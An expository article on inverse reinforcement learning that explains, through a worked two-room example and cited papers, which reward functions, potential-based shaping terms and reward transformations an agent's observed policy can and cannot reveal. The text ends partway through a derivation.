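# What an agent's behaviour reveals about the shaping terms, penalties and intentions behind its reward function

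## Rewards, shaping terms and the analyst's problem

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. A human designer writes the rule that produces the reward. This rule usually combines a statement of what the designer wants done with bonuses that speed up learning, penalties for things the designer would rather avoid, and conditions under which a trial stops.

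Now suppose that an analyst who hasn't seen the rule watches the finished agent, knows what it does in every situation, and tries to work out the reward from its behaviour. Even with unlimited observation, many different rewards remain possible, though under the right assumptions the analyst can say exactly which ones.

### The decision problem

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the full state of its environment (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) builds the process from a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state s′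 after action a in state s. The process also has a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. There may also be terminal states, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward. These represent the end of an episode, or single trial.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, π(a | s). Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that sequence is its discounted sum of rewards:

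G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows π:

V_π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The Q-function gives the expected return when the agent first takes some particular action a, and follows π only after that:

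Q_π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′)]

Here the expectation runs over the possible next states. The advantage is the difference between the two:

Adv_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

A positive advantage means that action a does better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. A policy's score is its value averaged over the starting states, and an optimal policy has the highest possible score. A process can have several optimal policies, but they all share the same value function, Q-function and advantage function, written V\*, Q\* and Adv\*. Under Adv\*, the best actions in a state have advantage zero and all other actions have a negative advantage.

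The example used throughout has two rooms, A and B, and an exit. In each room the agent can "go", which moves it from A to B or from B to the exit, or "wait", which leaves it where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for leaving B and 0 for everything else. The exit is terminal, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

The best policy is to choose "go" in both rooms. Going from B earns 1 at once, so V\*(B) = 1. From A, the same reward arrives one step later, so V\*(A) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that waits once in B and then goes gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, a loss of 0.1. Waiting once in A gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a loss of 0.09.

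| Room | Action | Reward now | Next place | Q\* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | 0 | B | 0.9 | 0 |
| A | wait | 0 | A | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| B | go | 1 | exit | 1 | 0 |
| B | wait | 0 | B | 0.9 | −0.1 |

This reward function contains no penalty for waiting. Waiting is worse for the agent only because it delays the reward, and at γ = 0.9 each step of delay reduces the value of future reward by a tenth. An analyst who saw the agent hurry through both rooms could easily suppose that the designer had included a time penalty.

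### What designers put into a reward

Real rewards have many more terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) catalogues the rewards that researchers have used to train driving agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. Among the most common terms are penalties for collisions, rewards for holding a suitable speed and penalties for straying from the lane centre. Many designers also add rewards for reaching the destination and for progress along the route, and penalties for jerky steering or hard braking and for running out of time. Some of these terms apply at nearly every step, and others only on rare events. Designers also choose what ends an episode, such as a collision, a drift of more than two or three metres off the path, standing still for 30 to 60 seconds, or reaching the destination.

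Lunar Lander, a standard practice problem in which the agent steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, has all of these elements in a few lines of code. The source file, *lunar_lander.py*, first computes a score for the current state. It subtracts 100 times the distance from the pad, 100 times the speed and 100 times the tilt, and adds 10 for each leg on the ground. The agent then receives the change in this score since the previous step, so it is rewarded for any progress. (This is a close relative of potential shaping, a kind of bonus that does not affect how a fully trained policy behaves.) Firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 per frame, and firing a side engine subtracts 0.03. According to the documentation, Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the reward on the last step of an episode is instead −100 if the lander crashes or flies out of view, and +100 if it comes to rest.

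It is natural to call the final ±100 the task reward, the part that expresses what the designer wants done, and the progress bonus a shaping term, a reward that is there to make learning faster or easier. The fuel charges are penalties. What the agent trains on is the sum, the total reward:

total reward = task reward + shaping terms + penalties

("Total" here refers to adding up the terms at one step. The sum over steps is the return.)

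These labels can be hard to apply. The lander gets +100 for coming to rest anywhere, on or off the pad. Only the progress bonus depends on the pad's position, so removing that bonus as a training aid would also remove the incentive to land on the pad. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) met the same problem when they reviewed 19 papers on driving agents. They were confident that 13 of the papers used shaping, but acknowledged that the boundary is not always clear when nobody has written down the true objective. Eight of the 13 were among the papers they studied most closely, and none of those eight explicitly separated its shaping terms from its true reward.

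### From behaviour back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem for agents that behave optimally and called its main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, explains that economists work on nearly the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application of these methods that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

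To infer a reward from behaviour, the analyst needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward turns into a policy. The simplest model is that the agent is optimal, but this narrows down the possible rewards very little. In the two-room example, an optimal agent always goes, which is consistent with a reward of 1, 2 or 50 for leaving B. It is also consistent with a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then optimal.

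An agent that sometimes takes the worse action gives away more, provided that its slips depend on how much they cost. Two models of this kind recur in the literature. A Boltzmann-rational policy picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its optimal advantage:

π(a | s) = exp(β Adv\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Adv\*(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ open to the agent. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply the agent favours better actions, and a very large β means that it nearly always takes the best one. An entropy-regularised policy, also called the maximal causal entropy policy, is the policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, namely 1/β times the entropy of its choice at each step:

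π(a | s) = exp(β(Q_β(s, a) − V_β(s)))

Here V_β(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_β(s, a′)) and Q_β(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV_β(s′)]. These are the value function and Q-function with the randomness bonus included.

The formulas look alike but describe different agents. With β = 10 in the two rooms and no randomness bonus after the exit, the Boltzmann-rational agent waits about 29 per cent of the time in A and 27 per cent in B, while the entropy-regularised agent waits about 37 per cent in A and 35 per cent in B. The entropy-regularised agent waits more because waiting keeps it in a room where it can go on collecting the bonus.

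An analyst can also run the calculation in reverse. If a Boltzmann-rational agent waits in B with probability 0.269, the log-odds of waiting are log(0.269/0.731) = −1, and dividing by β = 10 gives −0.1, which matches the table's value for the advantage of waiting. If the agent were entropy-regularised instead, the same arithmetic would give about −0.06, so the choice of behavioural model matters a good deal here.

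### What "identified" means

More data would not be enough to identify the agent's reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the problem of estimating the policy from that of finding the reward. The analyst can estimate the policy by counting. If the agent keeps returning to a state, the share of visits in which it chooses a given action converges on the true probability of that choice. The analyst can estimate the transition probabilities in the same way. With unlimited observation, the analyst would know the policy and the environment perfectly, but would still not know how to find the reward from them.

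Skalse and colleagues formalise this by treating a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns everything the analyst would see with unlimited observation. Here, f(R) is the policy of an agent trained on R. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. So f sorts all possible reward functions into groups, and the analyst can learn which group contains the true one but not which member it is.

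What remains is to describe the groups. A transformation is a rule that turns one reward function into another, such as "double every reward". Skalse and colleagues then define the key term as follows. The data identify the reward up to a set of transformations T when, for any two rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) if and only if some transformation in T turns R₁ into R₂.

The "if and only if" means that applying a transformation in T changes nothing the analyst can see, and that any change of reward outside T shows up somewhere in the data.

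Suppose that the reward for leaving B is doubled from 1 to 2. An optimal agent still goes rather than waits in both rooms, so doubling belongs to T when the data are an optimal policy. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10, the advantage of waiting in B becomes −0.2, and the probability of waiting there falls from 27 to 12 per cent. Doubling is therefore not in T for this agent, at least if the analyst knows β. If β is unknown, the analyst cannot detect doubling, because a reward of 2 with β = 5 produces the same policy as a reward of 1 with β = 10. The identifiability of a reward therefore depends on what the analyst observes and may assume, as well as on the environment and the discount factor. Most of the theory assumes that the analyst knows the environment and the discount factor.

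Rawat and Rust ask the most general form of the question, which is whether one can invert the map from discount factor, reward and transition probabilities to policy. They answer that one cannot without further restrictions. Working out exactly which rewards are consistent with a given policy takes more work.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. Someone who only wants to train a second agent to behave like the first can use any reward in the group, provided they all lead to the same policy. Someone who wants to predict behaviour in a changed environment needs to know more about the reward, because rewards that lead to the same policy in one environment can lead to different policies in another. An analyst who wants to know what the designer actually wrote has the hardest task, because they must distinguish that reward from every other member of the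 group.

### Two inferences

The analyst must make two inferences, which fail for different reasons. The first is from the agent's behaviour to the total reward. The map f limits this inference, but better observations or stronger assumptions can reduce those limits.

The second inference goes from the total reward to its separate terms, and from those terms to the designer's reasons for including them. Suppose the first inference has succeeded and the analyst knows for certain that leaving B gives a reward of 1. That 1 may be a task reward alone. It may equally be a task reward of 1.5 minus a penalty of 0.5 for a hazard in the doorway, or a task reward of 0.8 plus a shaping term of 0.2. A standard training algorithm receives only the sum, so the three designs produce the same agent, and no experiment on the agent's behaviour can distinguish them. To separate the terms, the analyst needs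 other information. For Lunar Lander, this is available in MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the same problem for research on multiple objectives. It reports the reward as four numbers (landing or crash, shaping, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel), which the ordinary version adds together. The designer's reasons are even harder to infer. According to a comment in *lunar_lander.py*, the ten points per leg are meant to make the agent lose reward if it bounces off the ground after landing. An analyst might guess this but could hardly deduce it.

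The terms and weights may also have less reasoning behind them than the analyst hopes. Knox and colleagues learned how eight of the author teams in their review had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or their weights by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A weight chosen this way is weak evidence of how much anyone cares about the quantity it multiplies. The same review compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher return. An analyst who recovered one of those seven exactly, and read it as a record of what its designers wanted, would conclude that they preferred a crash to a parked car.

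## Potential shaping and why a fully trained policy does not show it

A reward term that a designer adds by trial and error usually changes what the agent does, even if little thought went into it. Potential-based shaping terms are an exception. A designer can make such a term as large as they like, train the agent to the end, and get the same policy that the other rewards would have produced alone. An analyst who sees only the finished policy therefore can't tell whether the term was there.

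The family comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number. This is often a rough guess at how promising the state is. On every step from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the shaping term adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Terminal states have potential zero, which matters a good deal.

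### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that adding F to a reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the reward function and whatever the transition probabilities. To prove it, add up the shaping terms along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. For three steps the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

Each potential that the agent collects on arrival reappears with a minus sign when it leaves. Everything in the middle cancels, and for a sequence of T steps the shaped return is

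G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a terminal state, Φ(s_T) is zero. If it never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way G′ = G − Φ(s₀), and the agent does not control its starting state s₀.

The same reasoning applies from any state onwards, so for every policy π

Q′_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s)

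Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the original paper, notes that these identities hold for all policies, not just optimal ones. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so advantages do not change. It also subtracts the average potential of the starting states from every policy's score, so the ordering of policies does not change either.

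Potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged in all three behavioural models. The optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies depend on the reward only through Adv\*, which shaping does not change. The entropy-regularised policy depends only on the difference between Q_β and V_β, and shaping lowers both by Φ(s).

In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) reaches the same result by counting visits. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to s, with a visit at time t weighted by γ^t, and let μ(s) be the probability of starting there. In a process that never stops, the agent leaves s after every visit, so departures from s subtract d(s)Φ(s) from the expected return. Every visit except a start is an arrival, so arrivals at s add (d(s) − μ(s))Φ(s). The total over all states is −Σ μ(s)Φ(s), which does not depend on the agent's actions.

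### The two rooms, shaped

In the two rooms from the previous section, γ = 0.9 and the task reward for leaving B is 1. A designer who wants to encourage the agent to reach B might set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.5. Going from A to B then earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, leaving B earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and waiting in B earns 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. The table also gives the rewards for a second potential, Φ = V\*, which sets Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1.

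| Room | Action | Task reward | Total reward, Φ(B) = 0.5 | Total reward, Φ = V\* | Advantage under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A | wait | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| B | go | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | wait | 0 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational agent trained on any of these three rewards waits with probability about 0.29 in A and 0.27 in B.

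The 0.05 penalty for waiting in B has no effect on the fully trained policy because the shaping also halves what the agent gains by leaving. Under the task reward alone, waiting one step in B delays a reward of 1, which lowers the return by 0.1. Under the first shaped reward, the same wait incurs the 0.05 penalty and delays a reward of only 0.5, which lowers the return by another 0.05, so the total loss is still 0.1.

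The second potential is more extreme. It removes the reward for leaving B, which was all the designer wanted, and leaves only two small penalties for waiting. The total reward is now identical to the advantage. Someone who could see these four numbers would conclude that the designer wanted only to discourage waiting. This potential is a realistic choice, since Klassen's slides suggest approximating V\* as a way of finding a good Φ, because it makes the shaped problem easy to learn.

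Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping changes how the agent learns, much as different initial value estimates would. This effect is not visible in the finished policy.

### Whether any other shaping term is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping term does not have the potential form, adding it changes the optimal policy for some combination of environment and task reward.

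A step in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes it easy to see why. Suppose that all endless paths from any given state s collect the same discounted total of F, and write that total as −Φ(s). The first step of a path contributes F(s, a, s′) and the rest contributes −γΦ(s′), so F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential form. If F does not have that form, two paths from some state must therefore collect different totals. Suppose an agent can choose between those two paths, and the task reward favours the one with the smaller total of F, but by less than the difference between the totals. The agent then takes that path under the task reward alone and the other path when F is added.

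The result of Ng and colleagues covers a designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities, but designers usually know something. For example, the designer of a maze may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent won't jump from one corner to the other. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential shaping is still the only safe choice under many kinds of partial knowledge. Their condition is that wherever two different next states are possible, two different actions could lead to them.

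The analyst, by contrast, is usually looking at one agent in one known environment, where the converse does not apply. Many other terms can be harmless in a single environment, and Skalse and colleagues characterise the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

In the two rooms, suppose the designer adds a penalty of 0.05 for waiting in B and changes nothing else. No potential gives this term, because the zeros elsewhere force Φ(A) and Φ(B) to be zero. The optimal agent still goes in both rooms, but the Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour changes. Its advantage for waiting in B falls from −0.1 to −0.15, and at β = 10 it waits there 18 per cent of the time instead of 27. The first shaped reward in the table contains the same penalty, but there it does not affect behaviour, because the other entries offset it.

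### Progress bonuses that go round in circles

In the best-known shaping failure, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus whenever it headed for the goal, and riding the other way cost it nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and not punished for the rest. Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack the potential form, and Klassen uses the bicycle as an example.

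In a simple example, a few states in a row lead to a goal, and there is no discounting. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever and eventually collect more than it would get by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, the agent still gains 3 for stepping forward but loses 3 for stepping back. The round trip then totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

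With discounting, a loop can earn shaping reward. A loop of n steps that returns to s collects (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive when Φ(s) is negative. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against claiming that loops earn no shaping reward. Shaping still doesn't make looping more worthwhile, because the loop also delays all later rewards, which are worth V_π(s) − Φ(s) with shaping. If the loop earns no task reward, its net effect on the return is (γⁿ − 1)V_π(s), with or without shaping.

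The discount factor in the formula is easy to leave out. Lunar Lander's progress bonus omits it and is just the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Grześ gives this plain difference as an example of a term that is not safe in general under discounting. It equals proper potential shaping plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so on each step the agent also receives a small reward for being in a state with high potential.

That extra reward can change the agent's best policy. Suppose Φ(B) = 1.5 in the two-room example. Under proper shaping, leaving B yields −0.5, while waiting yields −0.15 per step, or a discounted total of −1.5 if the agent waits forever, so it leaves. Under the plain difference, leaving still yields −0.5 but waiting yields 0, so the agent enters B, receives 1.5 for doing so, and stays there.

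### Where the episode stops

The proof eliminated the term γ^T Φ(s_T) by setting Φ to zero in terminal states. Grześ constructs an example in which terminal states have nonzero potential. From a state with potential 0, the agent can move to goal g₁, which has reward 0 and potential 1,000, or to goal g₂, which has reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent picks g₁ even though its original reward is lower.

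This is consistent with the theorem, which puts no limit on a goal's potential in discounted problems. In the theorem, the goal is a state where the agent stays forever and keeps receiving shaping rewards. Each further step there adds (γ − 1)Φ(g), and the discounted sum of these terms is −Φ(g), which cancels the surplus. Practical training ends the episode on arrival, so the surplus is not cancelled.

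An obvious repair is to pay no shaping on the last step. Grześ had proposed this himself in earlier work and shows here that it fails, because the sum then ends with the potential of the last state but one, and that can vary between routes as well. What does work is to set Φ to zero wherever the episode stops. (With γ = 1 and an agent that always reaches some goal, any common constant will do. Klassen's row of states gives its single goal a potential of 9, which is harmless for this reason.)

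Lunar Lander resembles the failed repair, but here the failure is useful. Because the final reward of ±100 replaces the progress bonus on the last step, the earlier bonuses add up (ignoring discounting) to the lander's score just before the end minus its score at the start. A lander that comes to rest on the pad therefore earns a larger total bonus than one that comes to rest elsewhere. If the designers had used true potential shaping, with the potential set to zero at the end, the bonuses would have cancelled out and a fully trained agent would have had no reason to prefer the pad.

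A time limit creates the same problem in any state the agent occupies when time runs out. Suppose Φ(B) = 2 and the agent is in B with one step left. Leaving earns 1 − 2 = −1, whereas waiting earns 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, so the agent waits and forgoes the reward for leaving. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the time limit, waiting earns −2 and the agent leaves. Grześ points out that the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

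*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) applies the condition to adding a constant c to every reward. In a process that never ends, this is potential shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state, so it has no effect on the policy. In an episodic task it can have a large effect. Suppose we add 0.2 to every step in the two rooms, including the last. Leaving B now earns 1.2, but waiting there forever earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent stays. The matching potential is −2 in both rooms and 0 at the exit. It also adds 0.2 to each step inside the rooms, but it adds 2 to the step that leaves B, so leaving earns 3.

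When a designer makes one of these mistakes, the shaping term becomes visible in the policy, but it looks like a task reward. A leftover potential of Φ(g) at a goal has exactly the same effect as a task reward of γΦ(g) for reaching it. An analyst who watches Grześ's agent head for g₁ would be right to conclude that the total reward favours g₁, but would have no way of knowing that the designer did not intend this.

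### Potentials that change over time

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, perhaps because the agent's own value estimates have become a better guide than the first guess. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping term is

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

where Φ_t is the potential in force at time t. The sum telescopes as before, because the agent pays back on departure the very number it received on arrival.

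For example, suppose the agent waits once in B while the designer raises Φ(B) from 0.5 to 0.8. The wait earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and leaving afterwards earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, worth 0.18 after a step of discounting. The total is 0.40, compared with 0.5 for leaving at once. So although the wait itself earns a positive reward, waiting lowers the return by 0.1, as it always does in this room.

According to Bahrpeyma, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds or, in episodic tasks, the final potential must not depend on the action before it. The departure and arrival potentials for each step must also be the ones in force when the agent took that step. Many training algorithms can easily break this last condition because they store old steps and learn from them again later. If the software updates the arrival potential of a stored step to 0.8 but leaves the departure potentials at 0.5, waiting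 once and then leaving appears to be worth 0.22 + 0.45 = 0.67, and the agent learns to wait. Recomputing both potentials from the current Φ avoids this, but the reward then keeps changing while the agent learns, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will converge.

When the potential depends on something inside the learner, such as its current policy, the guarantee applies to a larger decision process whose states include those internal quantities. Bahrpeyma cautions that this does not imply that the original environment's optimal policy is preserved.

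### Potentials that depend on the action

Sometimes the designer's hint concerns an action, such as "turn right here", and is naturally expressed as a potential Φ(s, a). The argument about advantages then no longer holds, because each action's Q-value falls by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agent must add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

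If waiting in B has a potential of −0.2 and every other action has a potential of zero, the shaped Q-value of waiting rises from 0.9 to 1.1, above the 1 for going. An agent that takes the action with the highest shaped Q-value waits, but one that first adds the potentials back compares 0.9 with 1 and goes. Whether this kind of shaping shows in the policy therefore depends on the agent's action-selection rule, which is separate from the reward function.

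Behboudian and colleagues found this problem in a published method, dynamic potential-based advice, which learns an action-dependent potential from any advice a person gives. Its inventors had argued that no correction was necessary if the potential started at zero, but the agent must add back the current potential, which is no longer zero by the end of training. Bad advice could therefore leave the agent with a worse policy permanently. Adding the missing correction restored the guarantee, but then good advice no longer sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues instead propose pushing the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and fading the push to zero, so that no advice is left to distort the final policy.

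Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, raise the same difficulty, since most are not potential differences. One method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, adds the bonus throughout the episode and cancels all of it on the last step. This preserves the optimal policies if episodes end and no bonus depends on later actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and the agent learned to stand still. Because of discounting, the subtraction needed to cancel a bonus from the start of an episode grows with every step, reaching about 10¹⁹ times the bonus after 4,500 steps at γ = 0.99.

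Their own method does not keep the potential form. It separately estimates an action's value in task reward and in bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy on the task reward, the method cuts the bonus until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good on the task reward, the method raises the bonus where necessary to make it at least as good overall. The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would be clearly better. In Montezuma's Revenge, one version of the method scored higher than the uncorrected bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038), which none of the older corrections did.

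This invariance is weaker than the original theorem's. Forbes and colleagues require only that the best actions remain best and the others remain worse, by any amount. They give a second copy of the task reward as an example of a term that qualifies without being a potential difference. Adding it doubles the reward, which, as in the previous section, does not change what the optimal agent does in the two rooms but makes the Boltzmann-rational agent wait less often.

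## Which rewards fit an observed policy

Potential shaping leaves a fully trained policy unchanged, but so do some other changes to the reward. An analyst needs the complete list of these changes to know which rewards a policy rules out. The list depends on how the agent chooses its actions. It is fairly short for an agent that makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, and very long for an agent that makes no mistakes.

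### Any value function will do

With λ written for 1/β, the weight on the randomness bonus, the entropy-regularised policy is

π(a | s) = exp((Q_β(s, a) − V_β(s))/λ)

Let r(s, a) be the expected immediate reward, meaning the reward for taking a in s, averaged over the states the action might lead to. Taking logarithms, writing out Q_β and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γE[V_β(s′)] + V_β(s)

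The analyst knows the first term on the right from watching the agent, but does not know V_β, because it depends on the reward. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues is that the policy puts no constraint on it at all. Choose any function v of the state, and the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

produces the observed policy and has v as its value function.

To check this, suppose that v is the value of the next state. Action a is then worth r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)], which equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Putting this into the formula for the value function gives

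λ log Σ exp((λ log π(a | s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. That equation has only one solution, since each pass through it shrinks the difference between two candidate solutions by at least a factor of γ. Hence v is the value function, and the agent picks a with probability exp(λ log π(a | s)/λ) = π(a | s).

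The table applies the theorem to the entropy-regularised agent in the two rooms, with β = 10, γ = 0.9 and v = 0 at the exit. Each of the last three columns is a reward function that produces the agent's policy.

| Room | Action | Probability | v = 0 everywhere | v(A) = 0.986, v(B) = 1.043 | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | 0.627 | −0.047 | 0 | −1.847 |
| A | wait | 0.373 | −0.099 | 0 | −0.099 |
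| B | go | 0.648 | −0.043 | 1 | 1.957 |
| B | wait | 0.352 | −0.104 | 0 | 0.096 |

The agent was trained on the middle reward. Under the last reward, the designer seems to penalize the agent heavily for entering B and then reward it for staying there.

With v = 0, the reward is λ log π, and the agent behaves as if it cared only about the next step. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly set v = 0 by assuming that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. Such a reward always exists, but the agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to the other rewards that fit.

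Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk expected rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only k − 1 independent equations per state, or n(k − 1) in all. That leaves n free numbers, one value v(s) for each state. In the two rooms, half of the reward function is undetermined. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 9,000 equations for 10,000 unknowns, so only a tenth is undetermined.

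Changing these free numbers v changes the reward by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ, the potential from the previous section, equals minus the change in v. Rewards that depend only on the state and the action and fit the same policy therefore differ only by potential shaping.

Economists had a version of this result nearly two decades earlier. Cao and colleagues credit Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with a similar theorem for a different model of randomness, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, presents theirs as the classical identification result for dynamic discrete choice. In the economists' model, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the analyst can't see. Kang proves that when the shocks follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, this agent chooses with exactly the same probabilities as the entropy-regularised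 one. A record of choices therefore can't show whether the agent is randomising or responding to hidden shocks.

### Rewards that depend on the outcome

Designers often reward an action's outcome, such as reaching the exit, rather than the attempt. Skalse and colleagues therefore let the reward depend on the next state as well, which adds another kind of ambiguity. They use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the reward that leaves the expected immediate reward r(s, a) the same for every state and action.

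Suppose the exit door sticks, so that "go" in B works 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in B. A reward of 1 for getting out is then worth 0.8 per attempt on average. A reward of 0.8 for every attempt, successful or not, has the same average, and so does a reward of 1.25 for getting out combined with a penalty of 1 for failing, since 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The agent's policy depends only on the average, so it can't show whether the designer rewarded success, rewarded effort or punished failure.

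S′-redistribution also allows any reward for a step that can't happen, such as a jump from A straight to the exit. In a deterministic environment, it can change only the rewards for these impossible steps.

Skalse and colleagues prove that an analyst who knows β can identify the reward from a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy, up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. For the entropy-regularised agent, this result extends the theorem above to a wider class of rewards.

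For the Boltzmann-rational agent, the analyst first works out the advantages from the log-odds against the likeliest action, as in the first section:

Adv\*(s, a) = (1/β) log(π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s))

Now take two rewards R₁ and R₂ with the same advantages, and let Φ = V₁\* − V₂\*. Shaping R₁ with Φ lowers its Q-function from Adv\* + V₁\* to Adv\* + V₂\*, which is the Q-function of R₂. A Q-function fixes the expected immediate reward, because r(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γE[max Q\*(s′, a′)]. Once shaped, then, R₁ has the same r as R₂, and the two can differ only by S′-redistribution. The rewards that fit are those with

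r(s, a) = Adv\*(s, a) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

for some function v. This is the formula of Cao and colleagues with Adv\* in place of λ log π.

### Agents that never slip

An optimal agent gives away much less. Its policy identifies the reward only up to what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the state for which

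E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. This Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂, so the condition amounts to saying that R₁ and R₂ have the same best actions in every state.

To compare this with the earlier formulas, write c(s, a) for the gap between the two sides. Then the expected immediate reward under R₂ is

r₂(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] − c(s, a)

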